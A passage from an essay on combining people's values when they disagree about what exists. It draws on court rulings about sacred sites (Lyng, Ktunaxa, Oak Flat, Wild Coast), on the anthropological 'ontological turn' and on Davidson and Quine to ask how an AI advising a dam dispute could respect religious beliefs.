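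Levine and colleagues would have an AI go back to the people's interests and work out what they would agree to now. Their example is a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A sensible reader might let through an ordinary car carrying a doctor to the emergency, and stop an ambulance whose driver is on a social visit, because the purpose of the sign is clear. The dam agreement has no such single purpose, because Ana wanted to protect the spirit and Ben wanted to get a dam built.

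They could negotiate again, but the fallback has changed because the dam now exists, and if nobody agrees, the engineers may open the gates. Ana gave up her strongest position when she accepted the upstream dam, and she might have refused if she had foreseen this. She could have asked for a clause forbidding anyone to disturb the pool without her consent, which would have fixed the fallback for later disputes. Someone would still have to decide whether a week of muddy water counts as disturbing the pool, and if the three can't agree, a judge may have to.

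## How courts treat claims about spirits, souls and sacred places

Judges already settle disputes like these, often about beliefs they don't share. Courts in several countries start from the rule that a judge should not decide whether a spirit exists or a doctrine is true. They ask about things both sides can accept, such as what believers do, what they have lost and whether anyone consulted them beforehand.

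### Sincerity instead of truth

Guy Ballard, who led an American spiritual movement called I Am, claimed to be a divine messenger who could heal incurable illnesses. Prosecutors charged leaders of the movement with mail fraud, which requires knowing that one's claims are false. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Ballard*, the case concerned 18 statements, most of them religious, and the trial judge let the jury decide only whether the defendants sincerely believed them. In a 1944 opinion by Justice Douglas, reprinted by Oxford University Press, the Supreme Court agreed that the jury should not decide whether the beliefs were true.

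Justice Jackson dissented because he doubted that jurors could judge whether a belief was sincere without judging whether it was true. People judge a speaker's honesty partly by whether they can imagine anyone believing the claim, so jurors are more likely to mistake an unfamiliar faith for a fraud. An AI that checked Ana's sincerity would make the same mistake if it started from its own opinion of river spirits. It would do better to start from how common such beliefs are, and Pew's survey suggests they are very common.

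The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, believed that his faith forbade him to make weapons. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he resigned when his employer moved him to a division that built tank turrets, and Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. Another Witness at the factory saw nothing wrong with the work, but the justices declined to decide which of the two understood their religion correctly. The Court ruled for Thomas without requiring him to explain his objection in terms that the state shared. Its opinion, reprinted by Princeton University, holds that religious beliefs need not be "acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" to be protected.

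The British House of Lords applied a slightly stricter test in *R (Williamson) v Secretary of State for Education and Employment* (2005). Teachers and parents at Christian schools believed, partly because of the Book of Proverbs, that raising children properly includes physical punishment, which Parliament had banned in schools. Lord Nicholls said that judges may ask whether a belief is genuine but may not measure it against scripture or orthodox teaching. People who want legal protection for acting on a belief must also show that it concerns something serious, can be understood by others and is compatible with basic human dignity. The Lords accepted that the ban interfered with the claimants' religious freedom, but upheld the ban because Parliament was entitled to protect children.

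The sincerity test replaces a hidden variable that people dispute, the spirit, with one that they accept, Ana's belief in it. Ben doesn't believe in the spirit, but he has never doubted that Ana does. This substitution didn't hurt Thomas, because he wanted unemployment benefits and everybody agreed on what those were. It is a problem for Ana because she wants something for the spirit, which the judge won't consider.

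### Protecting the believer's practice

In the simplest approach, judges protect believers' practices without taking into account the things they believe in. An American father argued in *Bowen v. Roy* (1986) that the government would harm his daughter's spirit by using a Social Security number to identify her. The Supreme Court held that his religion could limit what the government made him do, but not how officials kept their own records.

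Two years later the Court extended this reasoning to land in *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association*. The US Forest Service wanted to finish a road through a mountain area in northern California where Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa people held ceremonies that needed silence and undisturbed surroundings. A study commissioned by the Forest Service had advised against the road because it would damage these sites. Justice O'Connor, writing for a majority of five to three, was willing to assume that the road would virtually destroy the tribes' ability to practise their religion. She still ruled against them, because the government was neither forcing anyone to act against their faith nor punishing them for it. She added that no government could function if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs, and that the land belonged to the government. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent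 that this left the tribes free to hold a belief they could no longer practise. Congress later protected the area, and nobody built the road.

The Canadian case of the Ktunaxa Nation is closer to Ana's because it concerned a spirit's home. The Ktunaxa call part of the Jumbo Valley in British Columbia Qat'muk, and believe that Grizzly Bear Spirit lives there. Glacier Resorts wanted to build a year-round ski resort in the valley. According to *Ktunaxa Nation v British Columbia*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, the province approved the plan in 2012 after nearly two decades of negotiation. Late in the negotiations, the Ktunaxa said that no compromise was possible because any such development would drive the Spirit away. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *Ktunaxa Nation v. British Columbia (Forests, Lands and Natural Resource Operations)* notes that the neighbouring Shuswap were satisfied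 with the changes to the plan.

The Ktunaxa lost in every court. Mondaq's *SCC Clarifies Application of Charter Protection of Freedom of Religion* reports that the provincial Court of Appeal held that religious freedom does not let a group restrict people who don't share its belief in order to preserve the belief's meaning. In 2017 all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the appeal. Lawson Lundell's *Spiritual Sites and Ski Hills* describes the majority's test, which asks first whether the belief is sincere and then whether the state has interfered with the freedom to hold it or act on it. The majority found no interference, since the Ktunaxa could still believe in Grizzly Bear Spirit and worship. In the words quoted by Raymer (2017), in *Building ski resort on sacred land not a breach of freedom*, the state has no duty to protect the "object of beliefs".

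According to Law Times' *Minister's decision to approve ski resort not engaging First Nation's freedom*, the majority also feared that a wider right would lead judges to scrutinise deeply held beliefs. So the rule that protected Thomas worked against the Ktunaxa, because judges who may not ask whether a spirit exists cannot find that it would leave.

Two of the nine judges avoided this conclusion. They reasoned that the resort would empty the Ktunaxa's religion of its significance to them, because they would see no point in praying to a spirit that had gone. A judge can recognise that loss to living people without believing in any spirit. The two judges still upheld the approval as proportionate, because refusing it would have given one religious group control over more than fifty square kilometres of public land. Their reasoning reflects more of what the Ktunaxa cared about, although a Ktunaxa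 elder might say that the main harm was the Spirit's loss of its home and that the emptiness of the prayers was a result of it.

The resort was never built. In 2020 the developer gave up its rights in return for public and charitable money, and the Ktunaxa began planning a protected area. At both Qat'muk and the Californian site, politics and bargaining prevented construction that the believers had failed to stop in court.

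### Oak Flat

The most recent American dispute concerns Oak Flat in Arizona, where Apaches hold ceremonies. The site lies over one of the country's largest remaining copper deposits. Reichman recounts in *Last hope to save Apache sacred land fizzles out at Supreme Court* that the federal government protected it until 2014, when senators added a land swap with the company Resolution Copper to a defence bill. The company would tunnel under the ore and let the ground collapse. The crater would be about 1,000 feet deep and nearly two miles wide, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing*.

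The nonprofit Apache Stronghold sued in 2021 under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Congress passed the act in 1993 partly to undo a Supreme Court ruling against two men who had lost unemployment benefits for using peyote, a cactus used in Native American ceremonies. Under the act's main provision, as quoted in Angelus News' *Mining that will destroy site sacred to Native Americans to proceed*, the government may not "substantially burden" a person's religion unless doing so furthers "a compelling governmental interest" by "the least restrictive means."

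The mine would end the ceremonies at Oak Flat for good. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided by six votes to five that Congress had kept the meaning of "burden" from *Lyng*. Under that meaning, a government that disposes of its own land without coercing anyone imposes no substantial burden, whatever happens to the land. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025 and rejected another request that October.

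Other opponents, including tribes, environmental groups and four Apache women, continued separate suits. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 13 March 2026, and the Forest Service signed over the land the same day. The women also argued that parents have a right to direct their children's religious upbringing, but Justice Elena Kagan refused their emergency request. On 29 September 2026, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026). Eleven judges dissented, and Judge Susan Graber wrote for ten of them, "We were wrong." An amended suit by Apache Stronghold is still pending. The Dialog's *Trump administration clears path for Arizona Copper Mine amid religious freedom dispute* reports that the company is keeping the campground open for now and that the mine should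 open by the mid-2030s.

A judge can see what the Apaches would lose without considering spirits, because their ceremonies take place at Oak Flat and Oak Flat would be gone. Protecting religious practice therefore fails to do what it is meant to do when the practice depends on land that someone else owns. Ana would be in the same position if the valley's council owned the pool. She could still believe in the spirit, but she would have to leave her gifts on the bank of the reservoir that replaced the pool.

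### A test instead of a total

The 1993 Act also lets a court decide without adding up anyone's scores. Suppose the council chooses the dam at the pool and Ana sues under a similar law. If the judge finds that the dam substantially burdens her religion, the council must name a compelling interest, and protection from floods would probably qualify. It must then show that no option less harmful to her religion would serve that interest. If the upstream dam also stops the floods, the council has to build there.

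Range scaling gave the same answer for three people, but its answer can change with the number of people on each side. If Ana had five neighbours who scored the options as Ben does, the dam at the pool would win by 500 points to 490. Under the Act, she could still win with a thousand such neighbours. The Act also requires no common scale, and Ben gains nothing by exaggerating his scores.

The test is much cruder in other ways. If the dam would work only at the pool, Ana loses however much she cares. If the judge follows *Lyng* and finds no substantial burden, the council doesn't have to give any reason, and the court doesn't consider the upstream site. The outcome depends mostly on the first step, where judges decide which effects on a religion count. Judges also still have to do the weighing that the test seems to avoid, because they must decide how much flood protection is enough to be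 "compelling".

### Spiritual loss as a loss to the living

Courts can also accept that people have suffered damage and order a remedy for them. In 1986 soldiers in Suriname attacked Moiwana, a village of the N'djuka, whose ancestors had escaped from slavery. The soldiers killed at least 39 people and burned the houses. The survivors fled without burying their dead. The N'djuka believe that the spirits of people who don't receive the proper rites become angry and can make their living relatives ill. They also believe that the survivors could not safely return until someone had been held responsible for the killings.

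The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided the survivors' case in 2005. Suriname had accepted the court's authority only in 1987, so the judges ruled on what had continued since then, including the failure to investigate and the survivors' exile from their land, but not on the killings. They found that Suriname had violated the survivors' own right to humane treatment, based on their fear and grief, including their fear of the spirits. The state had to pay each survivor $10,000 for this suffering and $3,000 for material losses. It also had to look for the remains and return them, prosecute those responsible, apologise in public and set up a development fund of $1.2 million.

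Judge Cançado Trindade wrote separately that the court should recognise "spiritual damage" as a separate kind of harm, which affects the bond between the living and the dead and which money could not repair. The rest of the court did not adopt the category, but much of what it ordered fits his view. Everyone can observe a burial and a trial, which comfort the survivors and, if the N'djuka are right, the dead as well. Such remedies serve people with either view of what exists, as the upstream dam does for Ana and Ben, whereas the payments serve only the living.

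Courts sometimes have to put a monetary value on a loss that nobody can restore. Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory government extinguished the rights of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples over about 127 hectares in the town of Timber Creek by granting land and building public works. In *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), the High Court of Australia awarded them about A$2.53 million. Of this, A$320,250 was for the economic value of the rights, set at half the price of full ownership, and about A$910,000 was interest. The remaining A$1.3 million, about four times the economic value, was for cultural loss.

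The evidence included water tanks that the government had built on the path of the Dingo Dreaming, the route of an ancestral being across the country. The judges compared the claimants' connection with their land to a single large painting in which the government had punched holes, so that the damage spread beyond the holes. They asked what sum the Australian community would now regard as fair for the claimants' loss, without asking whether the Dreaming itself had suffered.

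Compensation gives Ana's values some weight, but the amount comes from a standard she shares with Ben and Chloe, who may find it hard to imagine what she has lost. It also helps only people who are willing to accept money, and some people with sacred values would take the offer as an insult. The Timber Creek claimants had asked for compensation, and nobody had offered to buy their consent beforehand.

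### Making a river or a god a legal person

Lawmakers can give the disputed thing legal rights. Māori tribes of New Zealand's Whanganui River had pressed claims to the river since the nineteenth century, and Parliament settled those claims in 2017 with the Te Awa Tupua Act. The Act defines the river as an indivisible and living whole that includes "all its physical and metaphysical elements", and makes it a legal person. Two people, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, speak for the river. The Act also transferred the government's share of the riverbed to the river.

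Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court, though nobody thinks it has feelings. Ben could therefore negotiate with the pool's guardians while believing the pool is only water. The New Zealand statute goes a little further, since officials must take account of the tribes' understanding of the river when making decisions about it. But it preserved private property and existing permits to use or divert the water. If the valley passed such a law after approving a dam at the pool, Ana's guardians would have a say in how people ran the dam but no power to remove it.

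Indian courts have long treated Hindu deities as legal persons. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a family disagreed about whether one of them could move the family's idol to his house. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for India, held that the idol's interest mattered and that a neutral person should represent the idol.

A deity was also a party in the dispute over Ayodhya, where many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born. A mosque stood on the site until a crowd demolished it in 1992. The claimants included Ram, represented by a human "next friend", and the birthplace itself. The Supreme Court of India ruled in 2019 that the deity was a legal person, because this protects the religious purpose for which worshippers have given property. It refused to treat the land as a legal person. If faith alone could make land a person that owned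 itself, the Muslim claimants would have lost before anyone looked at the evidence. The judges awarded the site for a temple based on evidence of who had possessed and used it, and ordered the authorities to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere.

Legal personhood for the spirit does Ben no harm as long as the spirit's guardians only get a hearing. If personhood also gives the spirit title to the pool, the court has decided the case on Ana's belief, just as it would have decided on Ben's by ruling that there was nothing there to protect. The Indian judges saw this risk, which supporters of personhood can miss. Personhood also leaves open how much the spirit's interests should count when they are added to those of Ana, Ben and Chloe.

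### Consulting believers first

In South Africa, communities on the Wild Coast were able to stop an oil search mainly because the companies had not consulted them. Impact Africa obtained a right to explore for oil and gas off the coast in 2014. Shell bought into the project in 2021 and late that year prepared to survey some 6,000 square kilometres of sea by firing compressed air towards the seabed and recording the echoes. People in several coastal communities believe that some of their ancestors live in the sea and that it is important not to disturb them.

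The High Court halted the survey that December. In *Sustaining the Wild Coast Judgment*, Judge Bloem acknowledged that some people might ask how ancestors can live in the sea or be disturbed there. "It is not the duty of this court to seek answers to those questions," he wrote. He reasoned that if Shell had consulted the communities, it would have learned of their beliefs and could have discussed with them how to limit the harm. He also pointed out, for the benefit of outsiders, that people don't lightly disturb graves on land. Shell chose not to respond to the evidence of spiritual harm, so he accepted it as undisputed. The judgment therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the company had argued, for instance, that sound so far from shore would not disturb anyone's ancestors.

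In *Sustaining the Wild Coast NPC and Others v Minister of Mineral Resources* (Mbenenge, 2022), three judges heard the full case and found that Impact had advertised in English and Afrikaans newspapers, although most people in the area speak isiXhosa, and had relied on meetings with kings who had no authority to speak for the communities. The companies' safeguards included a buffer zone and observers on the ship to protect whales, but none dealt with the ancestors. The communities had asked for the chance to follow their own customs for dealing with a disturbance to the ancestors. The judges held that the minister should have considered the communities' spiritual and cultural rights, but left officials to decide how much weight these deserve.

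An appeal court agreed in 2024 that the exploration right was unlawful, but left it in force so that the companies could consult the communities while applying for a renewal. South Africa's Constitutional Court overturned that compromise on 14 August 2026, by seven votes to two. According to the court's summary, *Case CCT 194/24 & CCT 196/24* (2026), the majority held that consultation matters whether or not it changes the result, because having a seat at the table affirms people's dignity, and that offering it more than ten years late would imply to them that the violation had been merely procedural. allAfrica's *Court Victory for Wild Coast Activists* quotes Justice Jody Kollapen, who also refused to reduce the case to "a formal balancing exercise" that treated spiritual concerns as just another interest competing with economic development.

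The two dissenting judges would have ordered proper consultation and a new decision, which might have saved the R1.1 billion (about $68 million) that the companies had spent. Their remedy resembles a bargain in which each side keeps something, and it would be reasonable if missing information had been the only wrong. The majority's remedy has limits too. PortNews' *South Africa's top court blocks Shell from restarting Wild Coast seismic survey* reports that the companies may apply again if the government's moratorium on offshore exploration ends.

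Consultation alone does not protect a sacred place. The Ktunaxa had years of it, and Mandell Pinder, a Canadian law firm, thinks they weakened their position by disclosing the central importance of the Spirit so late. The Supreme Court of Canada called consultation and accommodation imperfect but "the best available legal tools", according to Torys' *SCC* (2017). In practice, they help by revealing new options. If Ana's tradition has a rite for asking a spirit's permission to build, she might score an upstream dam at 100 instead of 90 if the rite is performed first. A method that only adds up scores for a fixed list of options would not include that possibility.

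### Whether an AI could use these methods

An AI advising the valley could borrow some of these methods. It could accept that Ana is sincere without ruling on whether the spirit exists, look for the plan that burdens her religion least, and consult her before drawing up the options.

Courts, however, mostly review other people's decisions. Congress chose the land swap and a provincial minister approved the ski resort, so the judges had to decide only whether a protected belief should block those decisions. The rules about religious freedom don't tell an AI how to make the original choice. They also work best when protected claims are rare. If every bend of the river were sacred to someone, the least restrictive plan would be to build nothing, and the floods would continue. An AI that received all these claims at once would have to rank them, and so compare one believer's claim with another's.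 Judges can usually avoid that comparison because they hear one case at a time.

After losing in court, the Californian tribes could still turn to Congress, and the Ktunaxa had a developer who was willing to sell. Those later decisions could correct the judges' rulings because nobody had built anything yet. If one AI made the decision, heard the complaint and planned the construction, an error in how it translated Ana's belief would be harder to undo.

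The Wild Coast rulings also raise a difficulty for simulating a negotiation. The High Court treated the coastal communities' right to be asked as independent of what they would have said. So even if a model had predicted their answers exactly, and the companies had planned around them, the communities would still have had that right. On the Constitutional Court's reasoning, a perfect forecast of Ana's objections would not give her a part in the negotiation.

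## Anthropologists who say people live in different worlds

Judges who ask only whether Ana is sincere consider her belief in the spirit rather than the spirit itself. Some anthropologists object that saying Ana believes in a spirit treats Ben's view of the river as reality and hers as an opinion about it. They prefer to say that Ana and Ben live in different worlds.

Anthropologists call this approach the ontological turn. *Ontology is just another word for culture* (Carrithers, Candea and colleagues, 2010) reports a debate about it that took place in Manchester in 2008. Soumhya Venkatesan, who introduced the debate, explained that older anthropology assumes one world that many cultures represent differently, while the newer approach holds that there are many worlds. "Ontology" here covers both the things in someone's world model and how people sort them, for instance into persons and objects,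 or into what people made and what was already there.

### Jaguars and beer

The best-known advocate of this approach, the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, took it partly from the peoples he studied. His *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation* (2004) describes a set of ideas found throughout Indigenous America, which he calls perspectivism. On this view, animals and spirits have the same kind of soul as humans, and therefore the same concepts. Jaguars see themselves as people drinking manioc beer, but humans see them drinking blood. Tapirs see their ceremonial house where humans see a muddy salt-lick on a river bank. These differences come from their bodies, which can do and undergo different things.

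The jaguar's "beer" is one description of two things, so a translator who assumes the word refers to one thing will go wrong. The opposite happened with the planet Venus, which people once called the morning star and the evening star without realising that both names were for one object. There, a translator has to find the one thing behind two descriptions. Viveiros de Castro sums up the contrast by saying that Western thought has one nature and many cultures, while perspectivism has one culture and many natures.

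Perspectivism is about differences between species, and Ana and Ben are both human. But Viveiros de Castro thinks that anthropologists and the people they study are in a similar position. He calls it equivocation when two parties use the same word for different things without realizing it. He retells a story from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss about the years after Europeans reached the Caribbean. The Spanish sent commissions to find out whether the islanders had souls, while the islanders drowned Spanish captives to see whether their bodies would rot. Both wanted to know whether the strangers were human, but the Spanish doubted only that they had souls, and the islanders only that they had bodies.

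### Why "brother" was the wrong word

Viveiros de Castro illustrates failed translation with a pop album. The Brazilian musician Milton Nascimento spent two weeks with the Cashinahua, an Amazonian people, who welcomed him warmly and kept calling him *txai*. He named his next album *Txai*. A friend asked Viveiros de Castro to write a sleeve note saying that the word meant "brother" and expressed fraternal solidarity.

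He answered that *txai* could mean almost anything except "brother". A Cashinahua man uses it for his cross-cousins (the children of his mother's brother or his father's sister), his mother's father, his daughter's children, and any man whose sister he could marry. The nearest English word is "brother-in-law". A man would be most reluctant to use it for his own brother. The word can apply to an outsider who isn't a friend, and it applies even better to an enemy. In Cashinahua myths, the Inca are both monstrous cannibals and ideal examples of *txai*. The friend thought that an album called "Brother-in-law" would be ridiculous, and someone else wrote the note.

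Nascimento was right about how people used the word. The Cashinahua say *txai* where a Brazilian welcoming a stranger would say "brother". But the reasons for the welcome differ. Brothers have the same parents, so calling strangers brothers implies that everyone has something in common, such as being human or a child of God. Brothers-in-law are connected by a difference, because the same woman is a sister to one and a wife to the other.

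Suppose a survey meant to combine people's values asks Brazilians and Cashinahua whether people should treat strangers as brothers, translating "brothers" as *txai*. If both groups agreed, the survey would record a shared value. But a policy of making strangers more alike would serve what the Brazilians meant and might undermine what the Cashinahua meant. "The river should be respected" hid a similar disagreement, though Ana could have pointed that one out in words Ben also used.

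Viveiros de Castro thinks translators should carry on, but expect equivocation and keep it in view. He calls this controlled equivocation, in the sense that walking is a controlled form of falling. In his view, a good translation strains the translator's own language instead of the original. He criticises the common practice of avoiding this strain by treating what people say as metaphor. His colleague Greg Urban wrote that jaguars and pine trees are simply out there, whereas people have to create a society. The myths of the Shokleng, the Brazilian people Urban studied, come close to reversing this. In them, the first Shokleng carved jaguars and tapirs out of pine wood and gave them the markings of their own ceremonial groups. Urban called the carving a metaphor for the creation of the community, but Viveiros de Castro doubts that the Shokleng would agree. Ben treats Ana's claim in much the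 same way as Urban treats the myths when he says that her spirit stands for the beauty of the pool.

### Four ways of sorting the world

The French anthropologist Philippe Descola offers a more orderly version of the idea in *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2006). He starts from a person who knows only that they have an inner life and a body. This person can ask of anything they meet whether its inner life is like theirs, and whether its body is. The four combinations of answers give four ontologies.

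| Ontology | Inner life | Body | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Similar | Different | Much of the Americas, Siberia, parts of South-East Asia |
| Totemism | Similar | Similar | Aboriginal Australia |
| Analogism | Different | Different | China, West Africa, Indigenous Mesoamerica and the Andes |
| Naturalism | Different | Similar | Modern societies |

In totemism, the likeness holds between the humans and other beings in the same class. Among the Nungar of south-west Australia, one class included half the people along with white cockatoos, eagles, mosquitoes and whales. Naturalists think humans are made of the same stuff as everything else, but that their minds set them apart. Ben is a naturalist in this sense, and Ana's view of the pool is closer to animism.

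Descola says that anyone may use any of the four ontologies, although one of them dominates in each time and place. Venkatesan makes a similar point when she asks who has never shouted at a printer for breaking down before a deadline. On this account, Ana and Ben can understand each other's views. They give different answers to the same question, whether something at the pool has an inner life. That would help an AI looking for a common vocabulary, but Descola's table itself assumes a world in which everything can be sorted by mind and body. Descola replies that the distinction between mind and body is probably innate in humans and not a Western invention. If he is wrong, the table expresses a fifth ontology, his own.

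### Changing the concepts instead of the people

Martin Holbraad, who spoke against the motion in the debate that Carrithers and colleagues published, treats the turn as a method. Anthropologists usually use their own concepts to explain or interpret what people say. Holbraad thinks that if a statement looks absurd, the anthropologist's concepts may be too limited even to describe it, and that the anthropologist should then invent better ones. He and Morten Pedersen later set out the method in *The Ontological Turn* (2017). One of Holbraad's cases comes from Cuba, where diviners say that the powder they use is power. He asks what "powder" would have to mean for the statement to be true, rather than why they believe this of an ordinary powder. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ontological turn, the*, a practical reason for working this way is that thinking in terms of culture can stop anthropologists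 from understanding some of the people they work with.

In Ana's case, the method would begin with the phrase "lives in the pool". Ben takes this to mean that there is an extra creature in the water, like a large fish that nobody has caught. Ana may mean something that no search of the water could confirm or refute.

The Peruvian anthropologist Marisol de la Cadena applied the approach to politics. In *Indigenous Cosmopolitics in the Andes* (2010), she describes a 2006 protest in Cuzco against a proposed mine near the mountain Ausangate. She marched because the mine threatened pastures that local families depended on. Her friend Nazario Turpo, a Quechua ritual specialist, marched because he expected the mine to enrage Ausangate, which might then kill people. De la Cadena calls such mountains earth beings. She argues that the state can recognise Ausangate as a resource, an environment or an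 object of cultural belief, but not as a party to the dispute. She and Turpo both wanted to stop the mine, and she holds that the mountain and the earth being were neither one thing under two descriptions nor two separate things.

If these anthropologists are right, no neutral list of what exists is available for combining values. Every state in the list used earlier for the theorems contains the same river, either with the spirit or without it, and that is the river in Ben's world. Ana might say that without the spirit it would be a different river, or none. Bargaining has the same weakness. The editor of Viveiros de Castro's *Exchanging Perspectives* (2004) reports that Viveiros de Castro's work led the sociologist Bruno Latour to warn that even skilled peacemakers can make matters worse, because neither side is likely to know what the other thinks they are discussing.

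### Who lives in which world

David Graeber made the most detailed criticism. He had written in an essay on fetishes that Ravololona, a charm from Madagascar, "cannot really prevent hail from falling on anyone's crops." Viveiros de Castro (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Ontological Wolf?*, objected that Graeber had ruled out magical power as the Merina people conceive it, and had explained it with a theory they might not accept. Graeber (2015), in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying “reality”*, replied that people in Madagascar make remarks like his all the time.

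Graeber had spent over a year in a community that the hail charm Ravololona had once protected. Many people there called it a fraud but thought other hail charms worked, and a few rejected all of them. Arguing about charms was a popular entertainment. Nivo and Narcisse, a teenage sister and brother who had moved there from the city, told him that the neighbours had used harmful medicine on them. Narcisse said it had no effect on him because he didn't believe in it. Nivo had thought she didn't believe in it either, but she kept falling ill and concluded that she must believe after all.

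A theory that gives each people its own world has trouble accounting for this family. Graeber adds that none of the people he met called themselves Merina. Ideas about medicine were much the same all over the island, while ideas about ancestors varied from place to place. He asks why two villagers who can share a reality for medicine but not for ancestors can't share one with New Yorkers for epidemiology. Someone also has to decide whose word counts as the people's view. An outsider who tries to settle that by following the people's own ideas about authority must first decide whose ideas those are. An AI that put Ana's whole village in "the world of the spirit" would count the village's doubters as believers.

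Graeber's other complaint is that the approach protects everyone from criticism. Holbraad had presented this as an advantage, since it protects Western science and common sense as much as the people anthropologists study. Graeber objects that it means a Cuban diviner can never tell a scientist anything about the world they both live in. Following the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, he holds instead that there is one reality, which nobody will ever understand completely. His Malagasy friends' most common answer about spirits was that they didn't know. Graeber admits that he may be wrong about the hail charm.

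Some participants in the Manchester debate had raised similar doubts. Matei Candea, who sympathised with the turn, observed that anthropologists nearly always assigned ontologies to the groups they used to call cultures, such as the Maori or the Swazi, though they could as easily have contrasted two Jain ritual specialists who disagree about a ceremony. Michael Carrithers said an ontology consists of words and concepts, not reality itself.

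Defenders have several replies. Candea quotes Viveiros de Castro as saying he uses the word "ontology" partly as a tactic, to stop people from treating Indigenous thought as a kind of fantasy. Dierickx, defending him, says that the method is meant for thinking with other people, not as they do, and that critics of its contrast between "them" and "us" overlook its political purpose. In *Thinking Through Things*, the editors write that there are as many ontologies as there are things to think through, which means that worlds no longer correspond to peoples. These replies make the turn more plausible as a way of working, but they give up much of the claim that Ana and Ben live in different worlds.

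### Could anyone recognise a wholly different world?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the claim that people live in different worlds makes no sense in its extreme form, in which some people divide up the world so differently from us that we can translate nothing they say. Believers in these conceptual schemes usually say that each scheme fits the evidence in its own way. But sentences that fit all possible evidence are true, so an alien scheme would be a set of largely true sentences that we can't translate. Davidson replies that we have no idea of truth in another language apart from translation. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying that it is true if snow is white, which translates it.

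Davidson then considers the case where only part of a language resists translation. An interpreter has to work out what strangers believe and what their words mean at the same time, since each depends on the other. The only way to start is to assume that the strangers are right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter can therefore find disagreement only against a background of agreement. When a difference remains, the evidence doesn't settle whether the strangers have a different concept or a different belief. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether Ana and Ben live in two worlds or disagree about one.

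W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson, had raised a different problem in *Word and Object* (1960), the source of the rabbit story. He argued that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other, with nothing to make either one correct. Suppose two translations of Ana's talk about the spirit fit everything an AI has heard from her. In one, she fears floods, and a sound dam at the pool would remove that fear. In the other, she is attached to the pool, which favours the upstream dam. More conversation would probably rule out one of these, but Quine claimed that some choices between translations would remain after all possible conversation. Those choices could affect the totals.

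Davidson's argument is a weak objection to controlled equivocation. Viveiros de Castro explained *txai* in a paragraph, and his readers understood it, so he can hardly mean that people in different worlds cannot understand each other at all. He could object that charity favours the interpreter, because Urban was being charitable when he turned the carved jaguars into a metaphor. But Davidson requires only overall agreement, so an interpreter may decide that the Shokleng mean literally what they say about the jaguars and still think they are wrong.

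### What each claim asks of a method

If the strong claim is true and there really are many worlds, nearly every method of aggregation fails. The Pareto principle needs the same options to appear in everyone's ranking, and even Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on translation requires agreement about observables. If "a dam at the pool" is one event in Ben's world and another in Ana's, their scores for it can't be added, and they have no common offer to bargain over. But if their worlds were that separate, they would have no conflict either, and Ana objects to Ben's dam because it would stand in her river. De la Cadena answers that worlds overlap, and that people can act together where they do, as she and Turpo did. If she is right, Ana, Ben and Chloe can still score or negotiate over actions in the overlap, although they can't assume that the actions mean the same thing to all of them.

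The modest claim, that people should not assume their own categories when describing others, is much easier to accept. An AI that followed it would do more before combining people's values. It would let Ana describe the options herself, keep her words beside any translation, and test the translation on cases where it might fail. For example, asking a Cashinahua man whether he calls his own brother *txai* would have immediately exposed the mistake on the album.

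Such questions can prevent mistakes like one that collectors made in Papua New Guinea. Karen Sykes, who spoke against the motion in Manchester, described the *malanggan*, an elaborate carving that people in New Ireland show briefly at a funeral and then burn, leaving only a memory. Collectors saved some of them for museums. An AI that had learned only that New Irelanders value these carvings might also try to preserve them. Sykes thinks the carvers and the anthropologists are asking the same question about what a life is. That shared question is a better basis for conversation than the idea of separate worlds, and neither side has to adopt the other's answer.

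Indigenous scholars have applied the modest claim to AI. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Jason Edward Lewis edited after workshops in Hawaiʻi, asks designers to recognise that all computing technology is cultural. On that view, an AI that plans the dam from a hydrologist's model is not culturally neutral. *Abundant Intelligences* (2024), by Lewis and colleagues, proposes building AI from within Indigenous knowledge systems instead of adding Indigenous values afterwards. The 2020 paper says that its contributors do not speak with one voice, and it calls for systems designed with particular communities. This partly answers Graeber, since no outsider decides which views count as "Indigenous". But believers and doubters in Ana's valley share one river, so a system built with the believers would still have to take account of Ben's views.

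## Does a value outlive belief in its object? Free will and desert

When people change their minds about what exists, their values may or may not change too. If Ana stopped believing in the spirit, her wish to protect it might disappear, become a wish to protect the pool, or persist as a settled dislike of building there. The choice of dam can depend on which of these would happen. An AI that corrects or extrapolates people's beliefs therefore has to know what happens to a value when the person stops believing in its object.

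Desert, the idea that people deserve praise or blame for what they did, is a good test of whether a value outlives belief in its object. Many people think wrongdoers deserve punishment because they acted of their own free will. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has free will, but those who deny it still have to decide what to do with the word "deserve" and the laws based on it.

### Three views of free will

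Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every decision. Libertarians about free will (not the political kind) think that determinism would rule out free will, but that people have free will because some of their choices are not fixed in advance. On this view, a thief deserves punishment because he could have left the money alone, even with exactly the same past and the same thoughts.

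Compatibilists think people can have free will even if determinism is true. For some, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, what matters is that the thief responds to reasons. He understood why he shouldn't steal, and he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason, such as a police officer at the door.

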